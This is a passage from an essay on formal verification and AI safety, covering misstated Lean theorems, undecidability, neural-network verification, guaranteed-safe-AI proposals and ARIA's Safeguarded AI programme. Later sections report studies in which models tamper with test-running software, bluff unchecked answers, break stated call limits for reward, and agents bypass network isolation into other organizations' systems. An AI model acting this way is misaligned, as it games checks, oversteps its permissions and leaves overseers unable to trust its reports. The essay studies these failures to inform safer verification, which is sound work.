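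The maintainers also run AlphaProof and other provers on the statements to try to prove or disprove them. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake. This method finds statements that are false or much too easy, but it misses those that do not match what was meant and are still hard, like the seven in the audit. As provers improve, more of their successes will be real solutions, so a proof will be weaker evidence of a mistake.

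Another option is to have two people formalize the same text separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. This fails if they both make the same mistake, such as choosing the wrong meaning of "density". It can also fail because any two true statements are equivalent in Lean. Proofs of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, together show that the two are equivalent. A bad translation could therefore pass the check if a strong prover can prove both versions. The method works better for definitions, which must agree on every input, and for conjectures that no prover can yet settle.

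People can also reuse Mathlib's definitions, which many people have used and carefully reviewed. But an established definition may not mean what a newcomer expects. One Erdős problem asks about dividing a group, a basic structure in algebra, into pieces that together cover it. The first Lean version used Mathlib's general notion of a partition. For subgroups, that notion is based on everything the pieces generate when combined, which may be much more than they cover. Mathlib also lacks many definitions. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Buzzard noted that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture says two quantities are equal, and that Mathlib did not define either of them.

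Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof removes the temptation to adjust it to fit the proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called for ready-made files for many open problems, so that everyone could check a new proof against the same target. OpenAI took the formal statement for its Navier–Stokes proof from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation, so readers could tell that the proof established two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem.

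An ordinary theorem from a new paper has no such file. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Timothy Chow argued that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a theorem in Lean matches the one in a paper, even with the author's cooperation.

A person still has to read the formal statement, and how they read it affects which errors they catch. The audit in *Fyan* caught six errors, such as in the order of "for all" and "there exists", that had been missed when the whole statement was read at once. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* proposes linking each phrase of the text to the matching Lean code and judging each pair separately. This would make a missing hypothesis easier to spot, unless the original text had also left it out.

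### Why some specifications are easier to get right

STOKE's users write almost no specification, because a program they already have serves as one. They only need to list the outputs that the surrounding code will use. AlphaDev's specification for sorting fits on one line, but even that line has to define the order, as Neri's program for signed integers showed.

For AlphaProof and its successors, the difficulty of stating a problem correctly depends on the problem. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences carry relatively little risk of misstatement, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. In other fields, a one-line theorem may rest on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case because it needs few definitions, and experts had checked them long before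 the proof existed.

New software can be even harder to specify. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis means, but nobody has a complete list of what a program that opens ZIP files should do. Before lean-zip's developers could prove that it handled false file sizes safely, someone would have had to think of that case.

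## Where a sound verifier cannot be built

A more careful specification would close a gap like lean-zip's, but some goals can't be verified however much care is taken. Certain questions about programs are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. Others would take too long to answer. For much of what people want, nobody has a formal specification, or a model of the world accurate enough to check one against.

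### Undecidability

By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it returns 0 for every input. The same is true of any other property of programs' results that some programs have and others lack. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 50 instructions, which a checker can easily decide.

The theorem follows from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. Suppose a program H could always do this. Someone could then write a program D that reads another program's code and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own code. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own code, D would finish exactly when it didn't finish, so H can't exist.

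Program equivalence is undecidable for the same reason once loops are allowed. Pick any program P and write two more, each of which takes a whole number n:

- A returns 0.
- B runs P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't.

Both A and B always finish, and they give the same result for every n exactly when P never finishes. A program that could always decide equivalence would therefore also solve the halting problem. Even very short programs can be hard to compare. If P looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, proving A and B equivalent means proving Goldbach's conjecture. B needs a loop to run P for n steps, so STOKE avoids the problem by accepting only code without loops.

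A system can avoid undecidability by requiring a proof with each candidate and rejecting any candidate without one. The verifier then only has to check a finished proof, which always takes finite time. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build on George Necula's 1998 version of this idea, proof-carrying code. They point out that proof checkers can be very simple. One for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

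A sound verifier doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because it will reject some correct candidates. In any sound proof system, some equivalent programs have no proof of equivalence. If every equivalent pair had a proof, one could solve the halting problem. Given a program P, one could build programs A and B that are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, then run P while going through every possible proof in order of length. Eventually either P would finish or a proof that A and B are equivalent would turn up, showing that P never finishes.

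In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that undecidability needn't stop engineers, because they can design their systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify arbitrary software.

### A checker for programs with loops

Dahiya and Bansal (2017) reported in *Black-box equivalence checking across compiler optimizations* how often their checker could find such proofs for real code. The checker takes the unoptimized and optimized machine code that a compiler produced from the same C function and tries to prove them equivalent without information about which optimizations the compiler used.

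One of their examples adds up the positive numbers among the first n elements of an array. The unoptimized version updates the total in memory each time it finds a positive number. The version from gcc keeps the total in a register and writes it to memory once, at the end. The checker can't run the loop for every n, so it looks for a relation that holds each time the two programs reach the top of the loop. Here, the two programs' counters are equal, and the total in the first program's memory equals the total in the second program's register.

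The relation holds when the loop begins and each pass preserves it, as in the proof of insertion sort. When the loop ends, the second program copies its register to memory, so both programs leave the same total there.

The array has 144 elements. If n were larger than 144, the programs would read past the end of the array and might reach the memory location that holds the total. The two versions could then give different answers. Such a read is undefined behaviour in C, so the checker has to ignore the possibility, as gcc does. Including such rules raised Dahiya and Bansal's success rates by 15% to 52%.

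The checker found proofs for 74% of the functions in a standard set of C programs, across four compilers. Its failure on the other 26% doesn't show that the compilers made mistakes. The method works only when the two programs go through their loops in step, so it can't handle an optimization that changes the order in which a program visits the elements of a large table. It also doesn't cover programs that never finish or programs that run at the same time.

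AI systems can now write proofs that such a fixed method would miss. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

### When checking takes too long

Undecidability applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

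When programs run at the same time, a bug might appear in only one ordering of their steps, and the number of orderings explodes in a similar way. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave their steps in 184,756 ways, and ten such programs can do so in about 10^92 ways.

A proof can avoid checking every case, as the proof about the loop did, but somebody has to find it. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest splitting a proof into two shorter ones. If a proof of length 2n takes 2^(2n) attempts to find, two proofs of length n take only 2^n + 2^n. With n = 50, that reduces about 10^30 attempts to about 2 × 10^15. The split requires a good statement for the halfway point, and finding one may be the hardest part.

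Neural networks are difficult to check because they have few natural halfway points. Many networks use ReLU units, which are either "off", replacing a negative input with 0, or "on", passing the input along unchanged. Once the on units are known, the rest of the calculation is simple. But 100 units can have up to 2^100 combinations of on and off, or about 10^30.

A faster method keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. This is sound but may be too crude. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But the method keeps only the bounds 0 and 1 for each unit, which give bounds of −1 and 1 for the difference, so it can't prove that the result stays below 0.5.

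People most often verify local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's answer. For example, they might prove that changing the brightness of each pixel in a picture by up to 1% never alters its label. This is easier to prove than a claim about all pictures, because most units stay on or stay off under such small changes. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about a million neurons, in specialized cases, for local robustness and for bounds on how quickly the output can change. That figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from an unsigned web page. The size of the network also matters less than how many units might switch on or off.

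Proving local robustness doesn't show that a network is accurate, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only the region around the pictures someone chose to check. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect large language models to be easy to verify, because the models' inner workings look too messy. Even a much faster checker would need a formula that defines a good answer.

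### From a sorting routine to a user's interests

How much a proof can cover depends on the goal. For a sorting routine, a proof can show that every output is correct, assuming the processor's instructions behave as modeled. People then need evidence only about whether the chip follows the model and how fast the routine runs.

A flight controller also needs a model of the aircraft. Suppose a controller keeps the nose level. Let θ be the angle by which the nose is off and ω the speed at which that angle is changing. In a very simple model,

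dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −kθ − cω,

where k > 0 is how strongly the controller pushes the nose back and c > 0 is how strongly the motion is damped. Now define

V = ω²/2 + kθ²/2.

The rate of change of V is ω(−kθ − cω) + kθω, which simplifies to −cω². This is never positive, so V can't increase. If k = 4 and the nose starts 1° off, moving at 2° a second, V starts at 4. kθ²/2 therefore can't exceed 4, so the nose is never more than about 1.4° off.

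V is called a Lyapunov function. The proof that uses it covers every moment of the flight, and a reader can check it in two lines without simulating anything. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, describes training neural networks to find such functions for systems that are too complicated to analyse by hand. A separate checker would then confirm that the function works. The proof can't establish whether the two equations describe the aircraft. Ice on the wings might change k, and a broken sensor might report the wrong θ. Engineers rely on wind tunnels and test flights to check the equations.

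In medicine, the model is much less certain. Suppose a pump gives a patient no more than 10 milligrams of a drug an hour, the drug mixes evenly into at least 40 litres of fluid, and the body removes at least a tenth of the drug each hour. If the patient starts with none of the drug, its concentration can never exceed 10 / (0.1 × 40), or 2.5 milligrams per litre. An engineer could prove this about the model and prove that the pump's software respects the dose limit. But a patient with failing kidneys might remove only a twentieth of the drug an hour, and the concentration could reach 5 milligrams per litre. The proof also doesn't show that the drug helps anyone, which can only be estimated from trials in patients.

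A program could check that a persuasive essay has at most 800 words and that every quotation appears word for word in its source. These checks need no model of a reader, but they have little to do with persuasion. Somebody could train a network to predict readers' ratings and prove that an essay scores highly, but the proof would only be about the network, and a search for high scores would favour essays that the network overrates. Experiments can measure how many readers changed their minds, though another group might react differently. People would also have to decide whether a convincing falsehood counts as success.

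"Act in the user's interest" is harder still. Given a model of the payment software, an engineer could prove that an AI assistant can't spend more than £100 without the user's confirmation, but an assistant that did nothing would also meet that requirement. One could instead try to learn the user's interests from data, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is. For example, someone who orders cake every Friday may love cake or may be trying and failing to give it up, and the assistant would need to act differently in each case.

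Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a game in which a person and an AI system receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is, so the system does best by learning from the person. It may be possible to prove that the system benefits the person within the game, but the proof would depend on an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects what they want, which would have to be checked against evidence from real users.

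### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to systems as powerful as artificial general intelligence. AI would be allowed to find the algorithms, write the programs and prove that they meet people's specifications, but not to write the proof checker. Hardware would not run any program without a valid proof. Other dangerous machines would have the same checks, so a DNA synthesizer wouldn't start and a drone wouldn't take off without a proof of safety.

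They don't expect the finished programs to be neural networks. They think a network's advantage is that it can learn, and that once it has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case where a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and the team proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition already had a simple specification and a simple program, so the example doesn't show that the method would work for a chatbot.

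Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the "only path" to controllable AI. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They reason that because a computer has a limited number of states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful enough system may find it.

The argument is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But the shortest proof may be too long to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. And if the axioms describe the surroundings only partly, a safe system may have no proof, because it would fail in a situation that the axioms permit but that never occurs. For example, without the assumption about how fast patients remove the drug, nobody could prove that the pump's dose is safe, even if every real patient removed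 it quickly enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, make a broader proposal that allows for probabilities. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

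The world model, the specification and the verifier each have their own scale. The scale for world models runs from no model at all, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest level of specification covers everything people might want in every situation, and a more modest level covers a few limited properties that are easy to write down. The verifier's scale starts with informal testing, and only its top three levels, 8 to 10, give strong guarantees. At level 9 the verifier must produce an upper bound on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof must also be short enough for people to read.

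Their examples largely overlap with the series above. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is mostly that the two programs are equivalent. For a medical system, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. Those describe goals that nobody has yet turned into formulas.

AI that can write proofs has developed faster than anything else the proposal needs. In the same comment thread in 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and AI systems have since gone well past that level. Most of the dispute is about the world model and the specification.

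### Can people model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but it couldn't guarantee a safe landing, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

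Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models built on those laws. Other commenters doubt that this helps. One points out that nobody could derive the details of how water freezes from the basic laws without looking at real ice. Engineers choose different approximations for different jobs and check them by experiment.

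Knowing the laws would not be enough, because a prediction also needs the system's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Dickson gives two examples of how far we are from having those facts. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

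One reply is that a model doesn't have to be accurate if it is conservative, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second stops in 20² / (2 × 8), or 25 metres, if its brakes slow it by 8 metres a second every second. If engineers know only that the deceleration lies between 4 and 8, they can require a gap of 50 metres, and the proof that the car stops in time holds for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. A model might assume that a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to a certain speed, without predicting which way.

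This works for the car because a larger gap is still practical. It works badly when the possibilities include an unacceptable outcome that the system can't rule out whatever it does. A conservative model of an essay's readers would have to allow for one who reacts violently to any essay, so the verifier would reject every essay. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a conservative model of human psychology. Another commenter there thinks it is unrealistic to expect models that are both conservative and useful. Nobody has shown that such models are possible for most of what a chatbot does.

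Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models must be possible too. But a guarantee has to cover every way that something could go wrong, which is more than a system needs to predict to find one plan that works. A system might also predict very well but not in a form that people could audit.

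Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can question them. They offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding helped bring the rate below 0.4%. Dickson doesn't object to using models this way, but says that they give engineers estimates and that "guarantee" implies more than an estimate.

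### Bounds in place of certainty

Dickson says the proposal promises failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, since their specifications can include probabilities and they aim for a quantifiable risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system should then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

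(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Being 99% confident over a million steps requires an ε of about one in 100 million. The true risk may be much lower, because a mistake in the model doesn't always lead to harm.

The proof can't supply ε, the least certain number in the bound, so it has to be estimated from observations. Observations from normal use may be misleading if a strong search chooses the system's actions, because the search may lead the system into situations where the model is wrong. A probabilistic bound is still better than an unexplained assurance.

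Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the world stops matching the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and moves the system to a safe state. One critic argues that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This criticism is fair only if the guarantee is supposed to be about the world itself, because a guarantee relative to a model requires someone to check whether the model still applies.

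### Narrow tasks and broad harms

The specification can be harder to produce than the model. Dickson asks what it would mean to prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. The developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repost it. A genuine photograph can also mislead when presented out of context, so even a complete record of the facts might not settle what counts as misinformation.

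Software that deals only with other software has a similar problem. One commenter on Dickson's post imagines proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The program's own behaviour is easy to specify, and one could forbid it to affect anything else. But if it may send ordinary requests, the proof has to rule out every harmless-looking sequence of requests that breaks a server somewhere, which would require knowing about the bugs.

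Supporters of the proposal often answer by choosing narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right password, and DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens. Such a synthesizer could compare each order with a fixed list of forbidden sequences. An engineer could prove, without simulating any part of a human body, that the comparison never misses a match, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

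Another commenter calls Dickson's demand for a simulated human body a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. This is true of the synthesizer with a list, but Dickson's criticism does apply to another system that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine, which would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Verifying this requires a model of how molecules cause disease. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

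Omohundro's own aims in the discussion are fairly narrow. He wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and to put hard limits on the computing power AI systems can use. A commenter responds that a hostile system could build its own infrastructure out of reach. Omohundro agrees that hidden systems are potentially a huge problem and doesn't claim to have a full solution. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of verified software, but thinks it can't replace other AI safety work and that people who used only such tools would fall behind those with general AI.

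Even a good proof about a narrow task is useful only if it describes the machine actually in use. Anybody can recheck a proof in mathematics, but Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof. With a chatbot on the internet, the user can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This could help, but someone still has to establish that the factory built the hardware correctly.

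### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and should run until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in settings such as power grids only after a verifier had approved its outputs. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to require gatekeepers for all powerful AI.

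ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop the AI for this, but it cancelled that part of the programme in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every new frontier model had been more capable than expected. Ordinary models would probably soon have most of the abilities a special team was supposed to develop, so the team no longer seemed worth funding. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models.

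The plan for applications changed too. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced that a second round of funding for physical systems would not go ahead. As a reason, it said that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful system without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

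The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the obstacles described above are smaller because software can be modelled more exactly than a hospital or a power grid, and some of its security properties are fairly easy to specify. Ammann also cites the precedent of an earlier American programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power and water systems.

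In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting further proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. ARIA had not yet named the first cybersecurity teams. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. This is a sensible precaution because the attackers may find something the assumptions left out.

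The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects, some already finished, on languages for describing uncertain systems and proving things about them. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. The programme has not yet produced an AI system that controls a grid or a supply chain under a quantitative guarantee. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme funds tools that help people find mistakes in them.

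## What these systems show about powerful optimization

Many people worry that a strong enough search will find whatever its designers forgot to rule out. STOKE, AlphaDev and AlphaProof look like evidence against this, because they searched hard and their best-known results are correct. One could argue from them as follows:

1. These searches were powerful.
2. Faulty outputs that scored well were within their reach.
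3. Nobody adopted such an output as correct.
4. The verifiers explain why.
5. For the important uses of AI, people can build comparable verifiers or keep AI to tasks that already have them.

The conclusion would be that strong optimization does not by itself lead to specification failures.

Several people have come close to this argument, though nobody seems to have defended exactly this version. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, accepts unreliable AI wherever checking an answer is far easier than finding it. For example, a computer can confirm in a split second that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number, but finding the primes from that number is practically impossible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that replacing a learned reward with an automatic check leaves only one way to fail, which is to pass the check without being correct.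 Most of the failures described so far are of this kind, including the list of zeros and the GPU program that returned its input. The guide also puts Lean proofs and unit tests on the same list of checks.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also doubts that capable systems must search for loopholes, though she never mentions verifiers. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which reliably bring something about without searching for better ways to do it. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, and she sees no reason to expect it to find "new and strange routes" to a tidy house. She still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be sure of disaster. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that her objections either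 already have answers or no longer apply if the case for worry is stated slightly differently.

### Powerful at what?

The searches were clearly powerful, whether measured by the amount of computing they used or the quality of their results. But STOKE and AlphaDev could only write short programs and had no access to their checkers. AlphaDev's network learned to predict its score, but it could use the prediction only to choose the next instruction.

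Grace's description therefore fits these systems only partly. AlphaDev's swap move is a new and strange way to get a sorted list, but AlphaDev could get a high score only through the program it was writing.

Proof searches have a little more room to get around their checks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could trigger a bug in Lean with an ordinary tactic. Language-model agents have far more room. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on coding tasks with tests that could be cheated. They designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did, which was to tamper with the software that ran the tests. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, cites an incident in which agents looking for solutions to a task bypassed their network isolation and got into other organizations'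 systems.

So the narrow interface may explain part of what the argument attributes to the verifiers. A language model can have a narrow interface too, as when Comparator reduces a solution to plain data before checking it. This protects the check on a finished proof but doesn't limit what an agent does elsewhere while looking for one.

### Evidence for the opposite conclusion

The claim that nobody adopted a faulty output has some exceptions. Kowalewski praised a program from STOKE that gives wrong answers, and DeepSeek published three invalid proofs. In those cases the check was missing or had a bug. This supports the premise that verifiers kept faulty outputs from being adopted, but it also counts against the conclusion. If the premise is true, a strong search without a verifier should worry us, and the same record supports the original fear.

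The best way to test this is to keep the model and the task the same and change only what the checker covers. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes close to doing so with small language models. In one experiment, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the function fail, and it receives a reward r if the function does fail on that input. If it answers "correct", it receives b without any check, even when the function is buggy.

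Suppose a share p of the model's proposed inputs work. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so training should favour honesty when

pr / b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs well below the threshold, but in none above it. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because practice made the honest attempts succeed more often.

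A checker can confirm either answer to the logic puzzles. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with a valid certificate, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout training. Raising r works less well. When pr / b was 3, the two code models identified correct programs as correct only 45% and 52% of the time, because the reward for finding bugs was too high.

Verifiers with random errors may do less harm than verifiers with consistent ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that training tolerates a verifier that is wrong up to 20% of the time, and a rival view that training amplifies any cheating the verifier lets through. In its experiments, cheating increased as the same shortcut worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so what was learned on one prompt could not spread to the others. A fixed program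 that checks every answer tends to repeat the same mistakes, which makes them more dangerous than random ones.

Even a reward that measures the work perfectly can teach a model to break rules. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where it could finish the job within the rules but earn more reward by breaking them. In one task, the prompt always stated a limit on calls to an outside service, but extra calls got more work done. Only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, yet after 128 updates the model broke the limit and gained reward by doing so in 97.9% of its attempts.

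The remedy was to check the rule as well. A fixed penalty for any violation makes obeying the rule the better choice if the penalty exceeds the most that cheating can gain. If the best run within the rules earns 0.6 and the best violation earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. This works for a limit on calls because a program can count them.

The conclusion that optimization "by itself" causes no specification failures is true in a narrow sense, because a search can exploit a gap in a specification only if the gap exists. The practical question is how many specifications have such gaps.

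Grace would add that the size of the leak matters. She thinks people exaggerate the danger of leaving one thing out of a description of human values. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a network trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. This is less reassuring for formal verification, because people write specifications by hand. The sorting contract that allowed a list of zeros left out a requirement in this way. Goals learned from examples may avoid such omissions, but they don't supply a formula that a program can be proved to satisfy.

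### Tasks chosen because they are easy to check

The argument's last premise generalizes from these systems' record to the rest of AI, but that record is a biased sample. Researchers picked short sorting routines, code without loops and mathematical theorems partly because they could state exactly what counted as success. If a company has 100 jobs for AI and only ten have a complete specification, perfect results on those ten are almost no evidence of how AI will do on the other 90.

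Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), describes how the selection happens. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks quality closely.
- It can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

He says that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. His "verifier's law" is that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The law has held up well as a forecast of what AI will be good at, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will do the remaining tasks safely.

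People can enlarge the set of checkable tasks, which weakens the selection objection. Wei points out that writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance makes every later check easy. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his field has found ways to measure progress on several of its problems. He also says his team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where good work is difficult to recognize, and made little progress.

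Keeping AI to the checkable parts of a job is difficult. A commenter on Leike's post notes that even a well-defined coding project involves dozens of judgment calls, such as which results to plot and which odd pattern to mention. Grace thinks buyers will avoid systems with bad side effects, which would favour milder ones. But she concedes that the market will probably produce systems that are more ambitious than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

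### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking were nearly always easier than producing, people could hope to build the missing verifiers. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that it nearly always is. He wanted AI to do alignment research while people judged the results. As evidence, he noted that sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

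His most quantitative example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. That is only 14.5 percentage points above the 62.5% expected if each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Agreement also doesn't mean the decisions were correct, because both committees can fall for the same persuasive mistake.

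John Wentworth disputes this line of thought in his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. He thinks people get the opposite impression from problems in NP, a class defined by having solutions that are easy to check. He calls it "rather a less impressive claim" that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

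A commenter answers that whoever ordered the program can reject it if it is too hard to judge and ask for another. This is right for an automated search, which can still succeed after rejecting some correct candidates. Another commenter says that verifying should mean checking a proof that comes with the answer, as Lean does, in which case Wentworth's example is no longer convincing.

His broader point still holds. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. His opponent replies that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching each problem, and that once somebody points out a security hole, others can usually confirm it. A third participant asks how this process ever ends. An AI reviewer can prove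 that a program has a bug, and people can fix it and run the reviewer again, but when it finally reports that the program is correct, they have nothing to confirm. That last verdict is the unchecked "correct" in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, and a reviewer trained on the wrong payoffs would learn to give it too soon.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as checking. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Leike mentions smartphones, while Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, points to ordinary household goods with flaws that buyers missed. Alperen Keles distinguishes the facts a machine checks from a person's decision about which facts to check. Two people testing the same system would probably write different tests.

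Leike acknowledges that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and that if people can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. A sound verifier handles hidden flaws better than a human reviewer, but it needs a specification, and Leike's plan was for research that people would judge by reading it.

### What carries over from checked tasks

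AI may not need a verifier for every task, because a model that learns good habits on checked tasks might keep them on unchecked ones. The reward can't guarantee this. If every training task is checked, a model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when it expects a check earn the same reward, so something else in the training has to determine which model results.

Researchers have mostly studied the reverse case, looking for other bad behaviour in models that have learned to cheat on flawed checks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on its tests. The model scored 0% on their main test of wider misalignment, though they found some subtler bad behaviour when they looked for deception. Anthropic later reported that models that learned to cheat on its own coding tasks became broadly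 misaligned.

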